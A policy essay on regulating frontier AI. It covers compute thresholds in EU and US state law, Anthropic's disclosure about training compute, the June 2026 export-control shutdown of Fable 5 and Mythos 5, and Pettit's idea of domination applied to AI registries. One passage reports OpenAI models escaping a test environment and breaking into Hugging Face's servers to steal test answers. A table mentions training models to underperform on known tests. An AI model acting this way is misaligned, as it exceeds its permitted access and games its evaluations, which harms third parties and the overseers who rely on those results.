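A fixed number of operations trains a better model every year, because researchers keep finding more efficient training methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) places models evaluated on different benchmarks on a single scale and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ after *t* years, or about 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two. It will fall below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ after about 15 months.

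At a different rate, the fall to 10²⁵ still happens, but on a different date. It takes 25 months at threefold a year and 12 months at tenfold. The rate may also change over time. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) examined figures that OpenAI had published on its own models. OpenAI's pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training, has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Extra compute also lowers loss, so this isn't a new estimate of efficiency, but it is a reason not to assume that the sixfold rate is constant.

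To keep the threshold at the same level of capability, a legislature would have to divide it by six every year. After three years, the 2023 figure would have fallen to about 4.6 × 10²³ operations, which many more companies can afford. A fixed threshold, however, would cover a growing number of models. The Center for Data Innovation cites a projection by the research group Epoch AI that roughly 30 notable models will exceed 10²⁶ operations by 2027, and more than 200 by 2030. Both errors can grow at once, as more firms cross the threshold with models that are ordinary for their time and others match an earlier frontier model using far less compute than the threshold.

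In distillation, a developer trains a small model on a large model's outputs, and the small model picks up much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the compute. Reasoning models do a good deal of their computing when they answer a question, and none of it counts as training compute.

Defenders of a fixed threshold can fairly reply that a law about frontier models needs to catch only the leading developers, who can combine better methods with bigger training runs. An old capability that now takes little compute may also matter less, since defences against it have had time to improve. But this reply assumes that the leading developers' models will stay above the threshold.

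### Kaplan's disclosure

In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer gave a reason to doubt that assumption in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates of their compute had typically been too high.

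The legal significance of this figure depends on which operations it includes. Reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, now accounts for much of what the best models can do. According to a post on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning. California's act counts integer or floating-point operations from the original training run and from any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Anthropic's figure and the statute therefore cover much the same operations, and most of the year's Claude models were not frontier models under the statute.

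Anthropic is probably still covered. A company becomes a frontier developer once it trains, or starts to train, a single model above the threshold. Kaplan wrote "most", and a reply to backslashN pointed out that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models could well be the exceptions. California would then require Anthropic to have a safety framework, publish model reports, report incidents and summarise internal risks, but only for its frontier models. A model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations triggers none of these duties, even if it outperforms a rival's model trained with twice as many. A company that kept every model below the threshold would have no duties as a developer, however high its revenue.

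The same gap exists in New York and Illinois. New York's original act also covered distilled models, but amendments in March 2026 replaced its definition with California's. Illinois uses a matching definition.

The European rules would cover more models. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would fall outside all three state laws but use five times the EU's threshold. Its developer could try to rebut the presumption of systemic risk by showing that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, but having described the model as advancing the frontier would weaken that argument. The European Commission can also change its threshold without a new act of parliament, and the EU act mentions better algorithms as a reason to do so. California has only an annual review. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust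 the threshold by regulation when they narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns.

*California SB 53* (2025) recognizes part of this problem in its findings, which accept that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks and require further legislation. The findings do not mention frontier models that fall below the compute threshold.

Kaplan's disclosure also qualifies the claim that compute is hard to hide. An official with the right to see invoices could have checked the figure, but outside researchers had to estimate it, and their estimates were too high until Kaplan chose to correct them. California doesn't require a developer to file the number, so each company decides for itself whether the law applies.

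The French peasants who built dark houses were avoiding a tax, but an AI company has good reason to train with fewer operations whether or not a law counts them, because operations cost money. A compute threshold would therefore miss some of the models it was meant to cover even if every developer acted in good faith.

### Other units a law could count

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposed regulating the company instead of the model. A law would apply to firms with characteristics such as very high spending on AI research and development, and would look at how they conduct the whole business. It would cover these firms' models even if they fell below 10²⁶ operations or were used only internally. This seems the best answer to the gap that Kaplan revealed. It fails when a small company builds something dangerous cheaply or someone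 modifies a downloaded model, and efficiency makes both more likely.

California already has an entity test, but uses it to narrow the law. Legislators first added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening small startups, as an earlier analysis for the California State Assembly explains, and later raised it to $500 million. Revenue is a sensible guide to whether a company can afford a compliance department but a poor guide to danger, because a well-funded laboratory with nothing on sale has almost no revenue. California's strictest duties apply only to companies that exceed both the compute and revenue thresholds, so a company below either one escapes them. Covering companies that exceed either threshold would close some of these gaps but burden more firms. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, counts the choice of which companies to cover among the early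 decisions that will shape California's approach for years.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed another unit, pretraining loss. He suggested that laboratories commit not to pass agreed limits, based on loss and other measurements, until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Unlike compute, loss takes account of better pretraining methods, but it omits reinforcement learning. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose pretraining losses were about equal. They scored 127 and 149 on a scale of capability, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning. OpenAI also measured its loss on text from its own codebase, so another company's figure would not be comparable, much as a *pinte* in Paris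 held a different amount from a *pinte* elsewhere.

The Center for Data Innovation would have a federal testing body define frontier models by capabilities relevant to the risks in question. Such capabilities are the closest measure to what legislators care about, and the hardest to test. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no scale of AI capability has equal steps, as a thermometer does. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, a comparison that assumes a point means the same at the top of the scale as at the bottom. Lewis's objection matters less for a legal threshold, which needs only a yes or no to a narrow question, such as whether a model can break into a well-defended network unaided. In practice, however, testers can answer only once the model exists,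 and the result may depend on which tools the model is given.

| Unit | When officials can know it | What it misses | How a firm might adapt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Better methods, distilled models, computing done to answer questions | Train more efficiently; distil a larger model |
| Pretraining loss | After the first stage of training | Gains from reinforcement learning | Shift effort to later stages; choose a favourable test text |
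| Revenue | After the year ends | Laboratories with little to sell | Delay sales; license the model to another firm |
| Research spending | Partly in advance, from budgets | Cheap but dangerous models | Reclassify costs; move work to partners |
| Tested capability | After training | Abilities that the tests do not bring out | Test weakly; train the model to do badly on known tests |

Escaping two of these units at once would be harder for a company than escaping either one, which is an argument for using several. Americans for Responsible Innovation's proposal combines compute with spending but requires both, so it shares California's weakness. A company that never trains a model with 10²⁶ operations escapes the proposal's requirements however much it spends.

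What officials learn depends on how a law defines a reportable incident as well as on the unit it uses. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 700 AI agents joined the attack, essentially to steal the answers to their test, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. A California official told a hearing in August that the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report under the state's act. He was probably referring to the act's definition of a critical safety incident rather than its compute threshold. Much of that definition depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm, according to a summary by the law firm O'Melveny. There is no sign that the attack hurt anyone, so a better unit would not have led to a report.

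Commentators disagree about whether European rules cover the Hugging Face breach. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, reported that the rules might not cover the model that OpenAI blamed. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, hold that the incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. OpenAI did tell the European regulator about the breach.

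### Acting on an incomplete register

Critics who fear that a registry would put the whole industry under official control should find these gaps somewhat reassuring. Officials cannot suspend the entry of a model that was never registered, and according to Kaplan, most of one leading company's models for 2026 would not have appeared in a register that used the states' compute threshold. But officials who can penalise a company over its largest model still have some power over the rest of its business.

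Advocates of a registry lose more from these omissions. If Hadfield's registry used 10²⁶ operations as its threshold, and one developer reported that its model could help someone make a pathogen, officials would search the register for similar models and suspend them. Customers could then lawfully move to a model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ operations that has the same ability, and whose developer has told the government nothing about its tests. The officials would have disrupted many harmless uses and left the danger in place, perhaps believing that they had dealt with it, whereas officials who knew that the register was incomplete would at least ask who else might have such a model.

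The risk rises as a legislature attaches more power to the record. In November 2026, a report for California's governor recommended that the state be able to order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to build more powerful AI, according to *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). It also recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make the threshold matter less. If legislators instead attach the new powers to the existing definition, the state could shut down a model just above 10²⁶ operations but would have no authority over a better one just below.

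The obvious fix is to let officials decide which models count, as the European Commission can when it designates a model below its threshold. That would make the register more accurate, but critics of state power will notice that it also gives officials more discretion. A fixed number is crude, but a company can calculate where it stands, and an official cannot stretch the number to reach a company that has annoyed the government. A test of capability or a power to designate depends on someone's judgement, and definitions that follow the technology more closely tend to leave more to that judgement.

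## Whether a state needs a registry to control AI companies

Gaps in a register matter only to officials who depend on it. *Opacity as Constitutional Capacity*, a 2026 paper on privacy and state power, describes legibility as a "precondition" of a state's capacity to tax, enforce, coordinate and protect. Scott more mildly called an illegible society "a hindrance to any effective intervention by the state", and a determined government can sometimes overcome a hindrance.

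Calling legibility a "precondition" for control might mean that a state without it cannot coerce anyone, or only that such a state cannot choose its targets well or keep up the pressure for long. People who fear registries often go further and assume that control will follow once officials have the records. That assumption treats information as sufficient for control, which is easily confused with its being necessary. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

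Scott's own history counts against the claim about coercion. The French crown knew little about what its subjects could pay, but it still quartered troops on them. Such states did intervene, though Scott described their interventions as often "crude and self-defeating" in a passage quoted in First Things' *Legibility*. A ruler who knows little about a district can also let someone who knows more govern it. According to *Fiscal legibility and state development* (2024), a study of colonial Mexico, central rulers with poor information often let local elites govern for them, although this lost them revenue and control. Better information allowed rulers to monitor these elites and made it more attractive to replace them with their own agents.

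### Measuring legibility by mistakes about age

Testing whether legibility improves government requires a measure of legibility that doesn't already assume good government. In *The Art of Counting the Governed*, the political scientists Melissa Lee and Nan Zhang (2013) used errors in the ages people report to census-takers. The true number of people changes fairly smoothly from one age to the next. But people who have never needed an exact age, for a school, an electoral roll or a pension, tend to give a round number, so the counts pile up at 30, 35 and 40. Lee and Zhang argued that accurate ages are therefore a sign that people regularly deal with the state.

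Their 2017 article, *Legibility and the Informational Foundations of State Capacity*, applied the idea to 370 censuses taken between 1960 and 2012, according to Knowt's *Lee, Zhang*, a set of study notes on the article. They used the Myers index, which compares the share of reported ages ending in each digit with the tenth that one would expect. If *sᵢ* is the percentage ending in digit *i*, adjusted because fewer people survive to each higher age, the index is:

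*M* = ½ × (|*s*₀ − 10| + |*s*₁ − 10| + … + |*s*₉ − 10|)

The score is 0 if every final digit has its expected share of ages and 90 if all ages end in the same digit. It is roughly the minimum percentage of people who reported the wrong final digit. Canada scored 0.18 in 1991 and Pakistan scored 45.67 in 1973, while the average was about 8. Lee and Zhang subtracted the score from 90 so that a higher number meant greater legibility.

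They then compared legibility with income-tax collection in the provinces of 12 countries, including India, Brazil and Turkey, using 399 observations. They allowed for differences in income, population density, terrain and distance from the capital. A province one standard deviation more legible collected between a tenth and a third of a standard deviation more income tax, depending on the model. In a comparison of up to 111 countries, more legible states had lower infant mortality, higher literacy and more children in primary school. For Kenya in the 2000s, one standard deviation more legibility corresponded to about 17 fewer infant deaths per 1,000 births.

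Lee and Zhang stressed that these results were suggestive and did not establish cause. The literacy result needs particular caution because their 2013 paper lists schooling as one way people learn to keep track of their age. A country with good schools will therefore have both literate citizens and accurate census ages, whatever its officials do with the census. The tax result is less affected by this problem, but it comes from places where the state may barely reach a hill village. Governing an AI company with audited accounts and a legal department is very different.

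In *The Lay of the Land*, Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues (2020) measured what states do to collect information, not how accurate that information is. They recorded whether each of 85 states, from 1789 onwards, had a regular census, a civil register of events such as births, a population register, a statistical agency and regular statistical yearbooks. They then used a method from educational testing to estimate each state's information capacity from these five institutions, much as a student's ability is estimated from exam answers. Autocracies are evidently not the only states that collect information about their people, since extensions of the right to vote were associated with greater information capacity, although increases in political competition were not.

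In their theory, state capacity is the strength of a policy's effect on the outcome its makers want. That strength depends on the resources available to them, and information is one of those resources. A government with poor information can still issue an order, but the order is less likely to produce the intended result.

### Collective punishment in Iraq

Saddam Hussein's Iraq is an example of coercion by a badly informed state. In *State of Repression* (2018), the political scientist Lisa Blaydes draws on records from the ruling Ba'th Party's headquarters that became available after the US invasion of 2003. She argues that the regime never saw the whole country equally well. It could use more nuanced repression in communities it had penetrated, while those it found harder to penetrate suffered collective punishment (her argument is summarised in Musings on Iraq, *Review Lisa Blaydes, State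 Of Repression, Iraq Under Saddam Hussein*, 2025).

The regime's ignorance did not protect the communities it understood least, because officials who could not find an opponent punished his neighbours. Collective punishment also harmed the regime over time by hardening the divisions between groups and giving innocent people a reason to side with its opponents. Poor information can't explain all of the collective punishment, since the regime had other reasons for hostility towards some of these groups, and a single country offers no clean comparison. But the contrast between communities is still the best historical evidence that information affects how selectively a state coerces people, although selective coercion is still repression for those it targets.

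### Knowing who owes the tax

A randomized experiment in Liberia tests more cleanly whether information gives a state control. The economist Oyebola Okunogbe used a new digital property database to vary the tax notices sent to owners. *Becoming Legible to the State* (2024) reports that adding the owner's name and a photograph of the property raised the payment rate from 2 per cent to almost 10 per cent when the notice also spelled out the penalties for not paying. In a second experiment, delinquent owners paid more when they had reason to think that officials would collect. Okunogbe (2025) concluded that taxation requires both legibility and enforcement.

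The notices recovered their cost within a year, so the information was worth having. But more than nine in ten owners didn't pay, even though the notices listed their names and houses. France had a similar difficulty with its land survey under Napoleon. *The Limits of Information Capacity* (2026) argues that when politics is unstable, the fiscal effects of such a survey may stay local.

A state can also have a lot of contact with its citizens and still get little obedience from them. Lee and Zhang give the example of Italy, where people bribe inspectors and hide income because the authorities would otherwise act against them. Legibility therefore does not guarantee control even over ordinary taxpayers, who have much less money for lawyers than an AI company does.

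### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In April 2026 Anthropic chose not to release Mythos Preview, its model with advanced hacking abilities, to the general public. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* argued that no government could have stopped the company from releasing it. This was a fair reading of US AI laws, since California and New York require disclosure but do not let regulators halt a release. But two months later the Commerce Department used an export law to stop the next release.

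On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners. The federal government had no registry, but it had seen the model before its release. Executive Order 14409 had set up a voluntary scheme on 2 June for officials to preview models, and Anthropic gave them a preview shortly afterwards, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) adds that the US government was among the testers who tried to defeat Fable's safeguards in the weeks before its launch.

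Information from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, set off the shutdown. Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards and told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned this to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to two people familiar with Amazon cited by Fortune (2026). A source told Reuters that Jassy was not the only technology leader to raise concerns (*Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, Arab News, 2026).

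Officials spent hours on the morning of 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take down both models, without explaining the threat. At 5:21 p.m., a Commerce Department letter barred foreign nationals in the United States or abroad, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as the law professor Rozenshtein explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), so it switched both models off for everyone. Fable's users had lost access by about 10 p.m.

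The Trump administration and Anthropic still disagree about whether the export controls were necessary. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official blamed the company for not taking the government's concerns seriously. A source close to Anthropic replied that it had never refused to fix anything and had heard no details. Anthropic said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor software flaws, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the danger was as great as that of a working cyberweapon.

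### An export law without an obvious export

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which tells a company that it needs a licence for particular exports. These letters take effect immediately, without the public consultation that normally precedes a rule. The department had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the June order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model.

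The letter cited two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other concerns exports that might reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Neither provision is a very good explanation for why ordinary users in a country like Canada should lose access to a chatbot.

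It is also doubtful that Anthropic was exporting anything. In opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the department had treated the use of software over the internet as outside its export rules, so long as the customer received no technology or source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a user of Fable sees its answers but not its weights. Under the export rules, giving someone in the United States a finished program is not an export merely because an engineer might laboriously work out its source code. The same reasoning seems to apply to a model, though the department could reply that a rival can distil much of a model's ability from its answers. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June.

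Three days later the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with the foreign employees of those partners and of Anthropic. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable started to become available again the next day.

In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, to disclose malicious activity involving either model, and to work with the government on how it would release current and future models. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke these commitments or circumstances changed, according to Cyber Security News (2026). The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* makes the conditions sound like requirements for getting back online. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable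 5* describes them more warmly, as deeper collaboration on pre-release testing, information sharing and research.

### How much a registry would have changed

The US government took a leading AI product, Fable, off the world market in about a day, without a registry. Fable was already legible without one, because Anthropic had announced it, let officials test it and sold it openly. A company with customers all over the world can't hide, and officials needed little more than a name, an address and a plausible statute to coerce it. The order of events also counts against the word "precondition", because officials used coercion first and Anthropic promised regular information as part of the settlement.

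The order does fit the claim about selective intervention. The department wanted to exclude foreigners but ended up excluding everyone, because nobody had a reliable record of who the users were. A registry of models would not have helped, since it does not list customers. Officials first narrowed the controls on 26 June, using a list of partners they were willing to trust. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that OpenAI began restricting its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners on the same day, also at the government's request.

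A registry might have helped officials check Anthropic's main defence, that rival models could do the same thing. With comparable test results for Fable and GPT-5.5, they could have done so within hours, then either left Fable alone or acted against every model with the same ability. But they reportedly had no plans to impose similar controls on comparable models. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* objected to the selective use of export controls against a company already out of favour with the administration. Without common tests, it is hard to establish whether officials singled out Anthropic because of its model or its quarrel with the administration.

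But no registry entry at launch could have included the weakness itself, because Amazon's researchers found it only when they tested the released model.

The shutdown lasted only 18 days, but the government didn't necessarily end it for lack of information. The department cited a new risk assessment and Anthropic's promises, while several news outlets pointed instead to industry criticism and fear of losing ground to foreign rivals. A well-informed government might have given in to the same pressures. A total shutdown is also unusually easy to check, since anyone could try to open Fable and see that it was gone. If officials had let the model keep running but barred some of Anthropic's engineers from working on it, they would have needed access records or inspectors to know whether the company was obeying. The narrower an order is, and the longer it lasts, the more enforcing it depends on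 information from inside the company.

### Other ways for officials to find out

A registry is only one way for a state to get information about AI companies. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer-protection law, can compel companies to hand over documents and give testimony when it investigates unfair or deceptive practices.

Investigators can learn much more from a subpoena or similar demand than from a registry entry, because they choose the questions and can ask for internal emails as well as official summaries. But they have to know whom to ask, and they normally need a reason to ask.

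Suppliers are another source of information. Just Security notes that developers of frontier models depend on chips from a handful of firms and on a small number of cloud providers, so a government can learn much about large training runs by watching the sellers. Governments also hear from rivals, customers, employees and journalists, and from developers that volunteer their models for testing. All these sources have their own interests. Amazon may have been right about Fable, but a government that relies on calls from chief executives will mostly hear what they choose to mention, much as colonial rulers did from the local elites who governed for them.

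### Five known developers or five thousand unknown ones

If five well-known companies built every AI model that worried a government, a list of their names would be almost worthless, because officials would already know whom to contact. Officials couldn't see unreleased models or bad test results from outside. They could get some of that information by requiring companies to report it, and more by inspecting them, without a registry. The United States is still fairly close to this situation at the frontier. When the Commerce Department drafted its reporting rule in 2024, it expected the rule to cover no more than 15 companies.

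An official who needed two working days to find a developer and learn what it had built could cover five developers in two weeks. Five thousand developers, most of them unknown to officials, would take her 10,000 working days, or about 40 years at 250 days a year. Tips would also help less, because Amazon's researchers would not test the products of five thousand small firms. If one of those firms discovered that its model had a dangerous ability, officials without a register could not work out which other models were likely to have it. They would have to ignore the problem or restrict everyone, much as the June order shut out Americans along with foreigners. If a register held standard entries for each model, they could search for similar ones and leave the rest alone.

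A register is also hardest to complete where it would be most useful. If nine in ten of the 5,000 firms complied, 500 would still be missing, probably including many of those with the most to hide. Hadfield's rule that customers must check for registration would catch some of the missing firms, but not those that use their models only in-house. Officials would also need enough staff to pursue the firms they did find, as the unpaid tax bills in Liberia suggest.

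The frontier may move from the first situation towards the second as training becomes cheaper and more companies can afford it. That possibility makes the case for a register stronger than the June episode alone would suggest. But the case is only that a register helps a government intervene precisely and over a long period. A government can coerce companies without a register, and having one will not by itself make them obey. Even for precise and lasting intervention, "precondition" is too strong, because subpoenas, inspections and suppliers can provide some of the same information. Scott's "hindrance" is more accurate, since the lack of a register hinders officials more when there are more companies they cannot name.

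## The argument that legibility enables domination

A register that helps officials target a dangerous model can also help them target a company they dislike. Critics of registries worry about this even when the officials are decent, and Pettit's theory of freedom explains why the worry can be reasonable before anyone has abused the register.

### Why an unused power can dominate

Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, compares three accounts of what makes a choice unfree. On the first, which he finds in Thomas Hobbes, a person is unfree only if something stops her from doing what she wants. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that, on this account, a prisoner could free himself by learning to enjoy prison. Berlin therefore compared options to doors and required every door to be open, whether or not the person wants to go through it.

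Pettit accepts Berlin's point about doors but adds that it matters whether someone else controls them. If every door is open but a bouncer can shut any of them whenever he likes, someone who walks through does so only because the bouncer lets her. Pettit calls the bouncer's position standby control, and he counts her choice as unfree even if the bouncer never shuts a door. His oldest example is the slave of a kindly master, and a modern one is the worker whose employer may fire her at will. Both may do as they please for years, but only while the master's or employer's goodwill lasts.

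Pettit defines domination as a matter of degree. One agent dominates another's choice to the extent that it can interfere with that choice at its own discretion, "with little or no difficulty or danger", whether or not it ever does. Interfering includes removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or misleading the person about it. The power may be lasting or momentary, like a mugger's, and the obstacles to using it may be high or low.

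A register can lower those obstacles. An official might want to delay the next model from a company that has criticised her minister. Without a register, she would have to find out that the model exists, when the company plans to release it and which of its weaknesses would make a plausible pretext, but a register lets her look these things up. If nobody would punish her in either case, her power over the company grew when the register opened. On Pettit's view, a register could therefore do harm before anyone misuses it.

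Under the same definition, domination depends on more than information. The French crown dominated towns whose wealth it could not estimate. An official who would lose her job for misusing a register may have less power over a company than an unsupervised official who knows little about it.

Some philosophers object that theories like Pettit's find unfreedom almost everywhere, because there is nearly always somebody who could interfere but almost certainly won't. Pettit partly answers this by treating domination as a matter of degree, so that a power that would be difficult and risky to use counts for little. But he can't discount a power merely because its holder is kind, since that would make a kind master's slave free. Trust in the present officials therefore doesn't answer critics of a registry, but a penalty for misuse at least partly does.

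Pettit's theory is about the freedom of persons, and companies appear in it mainly as bodies that might dominate them. It isn't obvious that a laboratory worth many billions of dollars deserves protection from an official's discretion for its own sake. The people who work there or rely on its models have a better claim, and the argument about domination is most persuasive when it concerns them. When Anthropic switched off Fable in June 2026, its customers lost a tool they had paid for because of a dispute they had no part in.

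### Two warnings from 2023

The worry about AI and state power predates the laws now in force. In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard (2023), co-founder of the AI research group fast.ai, attacked a white paper that proposed safety standards for frontier models and possibly licences to develop them. Many of the white paper's authors had ties to OpenAI and Google. Howard argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it for a computer or a pen. A regulator that insists on such a guarantee must therefore keep the full model from the public and allow only a restricted service. He argued that this would give the few people who still have the full model an enormous advantage over everyone else, and that people who crave power would try to get jobs at the companies that have it or in the government departments that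 oversee them. A licensing board, he wrote, could become "potentially the most powerful group in the world".

In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics* (2023), the policy analyst Adam Thierer argued that a system for tracking computers might not stop someone from using a technology to destroy the world and "would open the door" to repressive control of communications and movement. He was answering the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had suggested that the world might need extensive surveillance to prevent such a catastrophe. On the blog Technology Liberation Front (2023), Thierer argued more sharply that some policymakers were about to trade a hypothetical danger from AI for a real one, authoritarian government control of computation and science.

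Neither Howard nor Thierer was attacking a registry alone. Howard favoured disclosure. He compared information about models and their data to nutrition labels on food, and he wanted companies to declare when they connected AI to sensitive infrastructure. Thierer was writing about worldwide surveillance, which is far more extensive than a quarterly questionnaire for 15 companies. A critic who applies their warnings to a registry has to show how it would lead to the dangers they described.

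### The four premises

The argument that connects them runs as follows:

1. Officials who want to control particular companies, and not just a whole industry, need information about them.
2. A registry supplies that information in a form that officials can use.
3. The records outlast the purposes and the governments that created them.
4. Nobody will reliably check what officials do with the capacity they have gained.

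If all four premises are true, people who build or depend on AI become subject to a power of interference that they cannot check, which Pettit calls domination. The premises come from different writers, including some who want registries.

### Selective control needs information

Hadfield based her proposal on the idea that "you can't regulate what you can't see". A critic can accept this but conclude that people are safer from officials who can't see them.

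The usual reply is that officials already know the main developers. They took Fable off the market without a registry, and they have other ways to hurt a well-known company that don't require reading its test results. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, writing in 2026 about the government's move to restrict Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, argued that the government has far more leverage over private companies than people had realised. For example, it controls permits for the new power generation that data centres need.

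This seems right about punishing a company, but less so about steering one. Officials who want to influence what a laboratory does next need to know its plans, such as a training run due in the spring, an unreleased model, or a bad result it hopes to fix before launch. Delaying a power station is slow and conspicuous, and other firms may need the electricity too, whereas a private request about one release, made at the right moment, takes little effort and may leave no trace. Officials also cannot single out a small developer they have never heard of. The first premise therefore holds for plans, unreleased models and obscure firms, but not for the five or six companies that everybody knows.

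### Registries make the information usable

Rulers have long used registers to exercise control as well as to keep informed. Hadfield recalls that medieval rulers granted guilds the exclusive right to practise a trade, and that the guilds kept lists of their members. These arrangements controlled who could enter the trade and divided the profits between the members and the ruler. A modern state can punish a lawyer or stockbroker by revoking their registration. Hadfield offers this history in support of registration, but a critic could cite most of it as evidence that legibility enables domination.

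In his 2026 essay *Locked Down*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht describes how officials might come to use what they see even if nobody gives them a power to act on it. His subject is the voluntary preview scheme in President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026. According to the order's text in the Federal Register, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which specialises in electronic intelligence, determines when a model counts as a "covered frontier model" and so falls within the scheme.

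Leicht thinks the important consequence of the order, though not in its wording, is that officials "will realise they could act" once the NSA sees the models first and the government has four weeks to consider each one. Someone will brief them on a frightening capability, and they will be able to delay the model's release without having to decide whether to block it outright. They can run the tests slowly, or return a call on Monday instead of Friday.

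Pettit's theory provides a way to judge whether a delay of this kind is trivial. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, explains that two ways of doing something are not separate options if nobody cares about the difference, as when a person can send a newspaper her opinion by post or by email. Releasing a model on Friday or on Monday may likewise be a single option. But if a rival is going to release a better model over the weekend, the two dates are different options for the developer, and an official who can choose between them has power over something that matters.

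The reply to the second premise is that access to information does not confer authority. An official may read all of a company's test results and still have no legal right to stop a release. Trump's order disclaims such a right by stating that nothing in the relevant section authorises "mandatory governmental licensing", as the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* reported.

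Leicht argues that the administration's influence over developers depends little on authority. It tells them that it would like a say in decisions that affect security, and they agree, partly because they share its fears and partly because they fear what it might do if they refused. Officials stopped Anthropic from giving more organisations access through its Project Glasswing programme, and OpenAI held back its GPT-5.6 models when officials asked. Leicht writes that after the export controls on Fable, no sane developer would simply release a frontier model again.

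That closely resembles standby control. The bouncer has shut one door, once, and everybody now looks at him before going through the others. But it is also largely a forecast. Leicht's examples show that developers comply with requests, but don't show how much they do so from fear and how much from agreement, and he thinks some of the officials' worries are justified. Pettit would still say that developers lose freedom, because a hindrance reduces a person's freedom even if she welcomes it, but how regrettable that loss is depends partly on whether they agree with the requests and whether the worries behind them are justified.

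Leicht's mechanism also depends on features that many registers lack. Officials have to see the model before release, and the developer has to wait while they examine it and fear what they will do if it doesn't. New York's disclosure statement, which is mostly names, owners and contacts, gives officials no opportunity to delay a release. The US draft rule of 2024 would not have made companies wait either. Officials who have information but no authority can therefore delay a release only if they see the model early and have some other way to frighten the company.

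### The records outlast their makers

The third premise is that control of a register can change hands. Fisher, in *Liberty by Design*, argues that anyone designing institutions for AI should assume that voters will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and should make those institutions strong enough for democracy to survive him. He is writing about AI governance in general, but the test is easy to apply to a register. Its supporters may trust the officials who will run it first, but they can't know who will run it in 20 years.

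The longer a register exists, the more likely it is that a government willing to abuse it will come to power, even if the risk in any one year is small. If that risk is 2 per cent a year and the years are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in 20 years is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about one in three. If the law behind the register expires after nine years, as Americans for Responsible Innovation suggests for its own proposal, the chance that it happens before then is about one in six. The 2 per cent is invented, and the real figure may be much higher or lower.

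Governments can close a registry, as President Trump ended the Biden administration's plan for quarterly reports. Howard was more pessimistic, warning that the effects of such regulation might be impossible to undo. He borrowed other writers' analogy with leaded petrol, which stayed in use for decades after people knew about lead poisoning because it was profitable to someone. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) sees a milder version of the danger in the June order. It notes that the order disclaims any licensing power but creates review periods, a class of trusted partners and an office for sharing information about software flaws, all of which could become mandatory for companies in practice.

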